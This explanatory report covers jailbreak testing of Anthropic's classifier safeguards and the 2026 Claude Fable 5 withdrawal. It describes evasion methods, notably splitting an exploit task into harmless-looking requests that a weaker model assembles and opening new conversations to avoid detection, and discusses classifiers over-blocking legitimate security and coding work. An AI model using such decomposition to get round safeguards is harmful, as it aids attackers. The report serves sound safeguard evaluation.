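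The rounds also differed in ways that affect the comparison. Anthropic used different models and, for the last two systems, replaced four of the eight questions. It raised the top reward to $35,000, paid extra for more detailed answers, and gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria. These changes should have helped attackers, which makes the later systems' results more impressive. But Anthropic also stopped deducting attempts from participants' credits. People may have made more careless attempts as a result, which would lower the number of vulnerabilities per thousand even if the system were no stronger.

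No attack got the final system to answer all eight questions in enough detail, so nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak. The participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours, and the one serious vulnerability took 30 hours to find. In Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025, people found one clear universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. At that rate, 1,736 hours of attacks would produce no universal jailbreak about 63% of the time. Finding none is therefore weak evidence that the new system is harder to break than the one in the challenge.

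The bounty programme can also miss attacks that other people can find. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, the version just before the final one.

### Long inputs, images and other harms

The attackers could reword and disguise their requests freely, so their low success rate is good evidence that the final system copes with new wording. There is less evidence about long inputs. In the analysis of recorded attacks, the researchers cut conversations off at 20,000 tokens, close to the 19,300-token average input length Anthropic had measured on Claude.ai. Many ordinary inputs must therefore be longer than anything in that analysis. This gap is important because reconstruction attacks hide a request in a long input.

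Kramár and colleagues tested simpler probes on prompts of up to about a million tokens. A linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99.1% of the attacks. A probe with a running average, similar to the one Anthropic uses, missed 1.7% but flagged 13.6% of harmless long prompts. A long prompt gives the probe more chances to raise a false alarm. In Anthropic's system, false alarms would mainly send more exchanges to the second stage, so the amount of computation might rise more than the number of refusals. Anthropic's probe uses more layers and a different training method, so its error rates could be quite different.

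The more recent *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) trains probes directly on long records of AI agents at work and labels each chunk of a conversation separately. According to the paper, a single label for a whole conversation makes it hard to tell whether a probe can distinguish a harmful request from a harmless reply. This criticism also applies to Anthropic's probe. Its weighted loss lets it ignore a harmless opening, but a test with one label per exchange cannot show whether it flags the right part of the exchange.

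*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports no tests with images or speech. The text classifier might still catch a harmful answer to a photographed question, because the answer is text. The probe's performance is harder to predict. It reads activations, which the model produces for any input, but Xiao and colleagues found that a model's activations when it answers risky image requests differ from those when it refuses harmful text. A probe trained on text might therefore miss some of the image requests that the model fails to refuse.

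The target questions were about weapons, so the results do not show whether the system would stop requests about fraud or self-harm. Developers can extend the design to other subjects with new training data, as Anthropic did for cyberattacks in 2026. Each extension needs its own tests, because harmless questions may be harder to tell from harmful ones in some subjects than in others.

### Conversations without the classifiers

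The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors help to train and evaluate models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges, none of which needed a jailbreak to get past the classifiers.

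Anthropic deliberately left other gaps by exempting some users from the classifiers. Its February 2026 risk report lists one large life sciences company that could exempt up to 10,000 users, and a few hundred other exempt users. Anthropic also offers Claude without mandatory classifiers to US government users with security clearances. It vets organisations before granting exemptions, and researchers studying dangerous diseases may have good reason to need them. But attackers could steal any exempt account, so Anthropic pays companies to watch for leaked access keys.

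The researchers found during development that bugs in the surrounding systems could also act as jailbreaks, and they recommend testing the whole system from end to end. A participant in the bounty for Anthropic's first prototype had already exploited such a bug.

### Attackers who adapt

Participants in the bounty programme could revise failed attempts, but the results cover only what they found in the time they spent.

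Automated attackers have since become a harder test. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against "the best defended systems". Anthropic later built its own automated attacker and compared it with the people in its bounty programmes between April and September 2026. The comparison paired each of eight questions about biological weapons with three generations of the classifiers in use, giving 24 combinations. The automated attacker beat the best human entry in 23 and tied in one. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

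Anthropic has not published how much detail the automated attacker obtained, or whether any single technique worked on all eight questions. Still, the result shows that skilled people who were offered a financial reward had missed better attacks. A developer with an automated attacker can find and fix more weaknesses before release, but someone with bad intentions who builds one could search just as quickly.

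## Claude Fable 5 in 2026: a model withdrawn over a jailbreak and a targeted fix

In June 2026 a report of a single jailbreak led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 worldwide, three days after its release. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of the model's safeguards. Anthropic does not describe their method as an image attack or a many-shot jailbreak, but its response included both a targeted fix and a much broader defence. The model can work on one task for many hours, so a harmful goal may be spread over hundreds of steps.

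### The safeguards at launch

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 went only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software. Anthropic was cautious because the model was very good at hacking. In one test, models had to turn known Firefox bugs into working exploits. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, its best model on general release until then.

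Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). The system card adds a fourth subject, the development of frontier AI models. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, Opus 4.8 usually answers instead, and the user gets a notice.

With this fallback, a false positive gives a user with a harmless question a slightly weaker answer instead of a refusal, so Anthropic could make the classifiers more sensitive. The classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but most questions about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8. The classifiers withhold the abilities that Fable 5 has and Opus 4.8 lacks, but an attacker can still get any help that Opus 4.8 provides.

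For cybersecurity, Anthropic used the design from *Constitutional Classifiers++*, in which a probe passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. The company started with examples of harmful exchanges, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it was most worried about, and then repeatedly added new attacks from automated attackers. It gave extra weight to long tasks carried out by AI agents, because these make large-scale misuse possible.

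The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts to exploit flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, but only after 27 turns on average. The model made no effort to hide what it was doing, so even an undisguised attack can make some progress before the classifiers stop it.

Anthropic also gave Fable 5 an unusually wide "safety margin": its classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless. Suppose a developer wants to withhold a plum cake recipe and blocks every plum dessert. Someone who tricks the model into explaining stewed plums has got past the classifier but still doesn't have the cake recipe. A wide margin makes it more likely that a jailbreak will produce only harmless information like this.

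Security professionals bear much of the burden of this margin. One practitioner told SecurityBrief that ordinary defensive terms, such as CVEs (the public catalogue entries for known flaws), frequently triggered the fallback. Anthropic's 5% is the share of all sessions in which the classifiers triggered, rightly or wrongly, though the practitioner took it to be a false-positive rate. Most sessions had nothing to do with security, so the share could easily be much higher for people who work in security.

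Anthropic's last new measure was to keep all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including business customers' traffic. Storing the traffic lets Anthropic look for attacks spread over many requests. Anthropic promised not to train models on the stored traffic and to log every time a person looked at it. Some customers, who were used to stricter privacy terms, disliked the rule. By September Anthropic was offering businesses new safeguards that it said were equivalent to keeping no data, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

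### Attacks on the safeguards before the suspension

Anthropic had several groups attack the cybersecurity safeguards before launch. Many of them worked on Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's, not on Fable 5:

| Tester | Model attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions about hacking, then several steps of some agent tasks |
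| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks, each for one task |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 | Five days to adapt one attack, about five more on another method | One Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 | About 20 hours | No jailbreak |

Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but AISI came closest. Its method worked on questions about finding and exploiting flaws, though it could not reliably get the model to complete a long task. AISI was still improving the attack when Anthropic released the model. Anthropic had expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, but AISI partly succeeded in less time.

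The bug bounties are weaker evidence than their size suggests. Participants had no direct programming access to the model, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they could not return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block. Anthropic's own automated attacker could go back, and it had up to 400 turns to get a model to complete a short hacking task, which it could break into smaller pieces. It succeeded on 73% of tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. Anthropic had chosen tasks that these models could usually complete, so Fable 5's low figure reflects its safeguards, not a lack of ability.

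Soon after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator publicly claimed to have jailbroken the model and posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry and explosives. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the answers did not come from Fable 5, and that the others contained only general information available elsewhere. It also argued that talking the model out of a refusal leaves the separate classifiers running. These classifiers are a strength of the design, because an attacker has to defeat two systems. But they also let a developer define "jailbreak" much more narrowly than usual, so that a failure of the model's own refusals does not count.

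### The directive of 12 June

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, the US government used its export-control powers to order Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

The order cited national security but did not explain the concern in detail. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it understood the government had learned of a jailbreak. It later confirmed that the source was the report by the Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several security flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

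Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and the flaws minor. It argued that every model on the market has some non-universal jailbreaks, and that a government that recalled models over them would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic still wants governments to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process with clear rules and technical evidence.

Anthropic then tested whether other models could match what Fable 5 had done. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If these tests are right, attackers could still get everything in the report from other models after Fable 5's withdrawal.

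The government had some reason for caution. The method had been demonstrated on only a few minor flaws, but it might also work on serious ones, and on 12 June nobody outside a small group had examined how far it reached. A suspension is also easy to reverse, unlike a serious cyberattack. But the same reasoning would apply to almost any new jailbreak of a capable model. On the published evidence, AISI's jailbreak, which Anthropic had disclosed at launch, looks more worrying than Amazon's because it covered several kinds of question and sometimes several steps of an attack.

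On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. Tom's Hardware reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reviewed the safeguards. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

### What the new classifier fixed

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

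Every attempt behind the 99% figure used the same technique, so the figure is no evidence that the classifier stops other techniques. The classifier may well stop some related attacks, since it detects a kind of behaviour and not just a form of words. Anthropic does not say how many attempts it made, how far it varied the wording, or whether anyone who knew about the new classifier tried to get round it.

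Under the fix, blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just shown could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, but Anthropic had said that other public models could find these flaws without a jailbreak. The new classifier therefore did little to stop attackers from getting the same results. It was more useful for closing a gap in the safety margin before someone could extend the method to more dangerous work, and it presumably helped satisfy the government.

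Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure. Software development is one of the main uses of Fable 5, so even a small increase would affect many programmers.

CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both versions were extremely strong. This suggests that most of the protection came from measures already in place at launch: the original classifiers, the model's training to refuse, and the review of stored traffic. The evidence for these measures is stronger than the evidence for the fix, because AISI and other testers attacked them using methods they chose themselves.

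### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Part of the dispute was about how serious the jailbreak was, and there was no agreed way to decide. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Anthropic proposes scoring a jailbreak on four axes:

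| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do as much | The output greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single flaw | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It took months of specialist work, or the finder keeps it secret | It is already public |

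The scores add up to a provisional level. Reviewers can raise that level, for example if a jailbreak will take a long time to fix, but they cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. The jailbreak in Amazon's report would probably be CJS-0 under this rule, because Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same.

The breadth axis separates narrow jailbreaks from universal ones. A technique that works on only one flaw scores zero, and a universal jailbreak scores near the top. Breadth matters because an attacker can reuse a broad technique on many victims, and because a broad technique is more likely to cover every step of a real attack, which usually has several. Breadth also affects which repair makes sense. A developer can reasonably answer a narrow jailbreak with a targeted fix, but a universal one means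 the defence has failed across a whole field.

Because the scale adds the scores on its four axes, a narrow jailbreak that is public and easy could get the same level as a universal one that is secret and difficult. The two call for different responses, so the separate scores may be more useful than the total.

A jailbreak's capability gain also changes as other tools improve. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0, because any scanner can find the flaw. This is a sensible way to measure what a jailbreak adds, but it means that jailbreaks are rated less severe as dangerous abilities spread. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro has now roughly matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, so a jailbreak that unlocked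 those abilities in Fable 5 would be rated much less severe than it would have been in June.

It matters who does the scoring, because the developer benefits from a low score. Anthropic has invited criticism of the draft, promised to share serious jailbreaks with the government, and opened a HackerOne programme for reports about Fable 5. It also planned a team to monitor the main reporting channels 24 hours a day.

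### Fewer false positives in Fable 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. It trained the cybersecurity classifiers as before but changed what they should block. Fable 5.1 lets anyone look for security flaws in source code, the form programmers write. The classifiers still block searches for flaws in compiled programs, the form computers run. Defenders usually have the source code of their own software, while attackers often have only the compiled version.

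Amazon's report had caused alarm in June because Fable 5 identified security flaws, but less than three months later Anthropic deliberately allowed much of that work. Whether an answer counts as the result of a jailbreak depends partly on which requests the developer chooses to block, and Anthropic had chosen to block many that it considered harmless.

The new version also blocked much less defensive work, such as writing secure code and fixing known flaws. Anthropic expected it to produce far fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though still more than Claude Opus 5, a less capable model with a narrower margin. The classifiers flagged every harmful example in Anthropic's coverage test, so the reduction in blocked defensive work did not come from missing plain harmful requests.

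The safeguards still reduced performance on some work outside security. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that, in Anthropic's own results, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The two models share the same weights, and the blog post attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards triggering on tasks unrelated to hacking.

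Against Anthropic's automated attacker, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. Anthropic had changed the set of tasks and rerun all the models, so the results for the two models are comparable with each other but not with the 5% from June. The tasks included ransomware, stealing data and exploiting real flaws. A program checked whether each attack had worked, which is a stricter test than asking a language model whether an answer looks harmful.

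Outside testers had little success with the methods they tried. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use. The security company Gray Swan ran its own automated attacker on 200 questions, half harmful and half with both good and bad uses. It got useful answers to two, both from the second group. AISI had made the most progress against Fable 5, but Anthropic's account of these tests includes no new result from AISI.

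### A forbidden task in permitted pieces

Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests. In each task, its red-teamers had to reproduce an exploit for a publicly documented flaw. They never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone and found no universal jailbreak, but they reported 11 possible breaks on four tasks.

Anthropic reviewed the records and concluded that one of the 11 involved only finding and repairing a flaw, which its rules allow. In the other ten, the red-teamers had split the task into separate defensive or educational requests, such as for a repair and a test to check it, an explanation of a type of flaw, or a small general-purpose tool. They did not show Fable 5.1 the target or tell it the goal. When a request did state the goal, the safeguards blocked it.

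Four of these ten attempts produced a working exploit, each with the help of a second, less capable model. In three, the weaker model assembled the exploit from material that Fable 5.1 had supplied. In the fourth, which concerned Log4Shell, Fable 5.1 wrote some of the parts in separate conversations and ran the script that combined them, while the weaker model wrote the part that aimed the attack at its target.

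In the plum cake example, one person asks how to stone plums, another how to cream butter and sugar, and a third what temperature suits a dense batter. A friend who is willing to share the recipe but doesn't know it then pieces it together from the answers. A filter could prevent this only by refusing ordinary baking questions.

In the reconstruction attacks on Anthropic's first classifiers, the model itself put the pieces back together, so an exchange classifier could check the result. Here, the finished exploit never had to appear in an exchange with the guarded model. 10a Labs tested the safeguards in June and found that they detected a harmful pattern once enough of the pieces appeared together. Training on long tasks probably helps with that, but an attacker can avoid detection by starting a new conversation for each piece.

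How much this matters depends on what Fable 5.1 contributed. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results without it, which would mean the attackers gained very little. This is plausible for well-documented flaws such as Log4Shell, but it is an expectation, not a test result. Anthropic could test it directly by giving the same red-teamers the same tasks and hours with only the weaker model. Fable 5.1 might contribute more when a flaw is undocumented, because its pieces could contain ideas that a weaker model would not have had.

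The attacks were slow. Each took a lot of manual effort and worked on only one task, so they would score low for breadth and ease on the severity scale. Automation might reduce that effort considerably. Anthropic may be able to use the 30-day record to connect the pieces afterwards, if they come from accounts it can link to each other.

Fable 5's safeguards cover more than the June repair did, but they still focus mainly on a few high-risk subjects. Results from Gray Swan and AISI show that the safeguards can withstand many attacks their builders did not choose, at least for a time. Anthropic's reports on the cybersecurity tests give no separate results for requests in images, even though Fable 5 can rebuild a web application from screenshots.

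### Checking the user as well as the request

A company may hire someone to break into its own network, and that person's requests can be worded identically to a criminal's. Anthropic therefore blocks such requests in Fable 5 for everyone until it can better identify legitimate users.

Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, is again the same model as its Mythos counterpart. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, notes that the two differ only in how much their safeguards allow, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic invites organisations with legitimate needs to apply for the less restricted version through verification programmes, which it had recently expanded.

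Verifying users lets Anthropic keep a wide safety margin for the general public while giving defenders the help they need. But it creates accounts worth stealing, as the exemptions from the biological classifiers do, and it excludes people who cannot easily prove who they are, such as independent security researchers. When a task is split into pieces that look harmless, checking the user may still be the better safeguard, because each piece gives a classifier little evidence of misuse.
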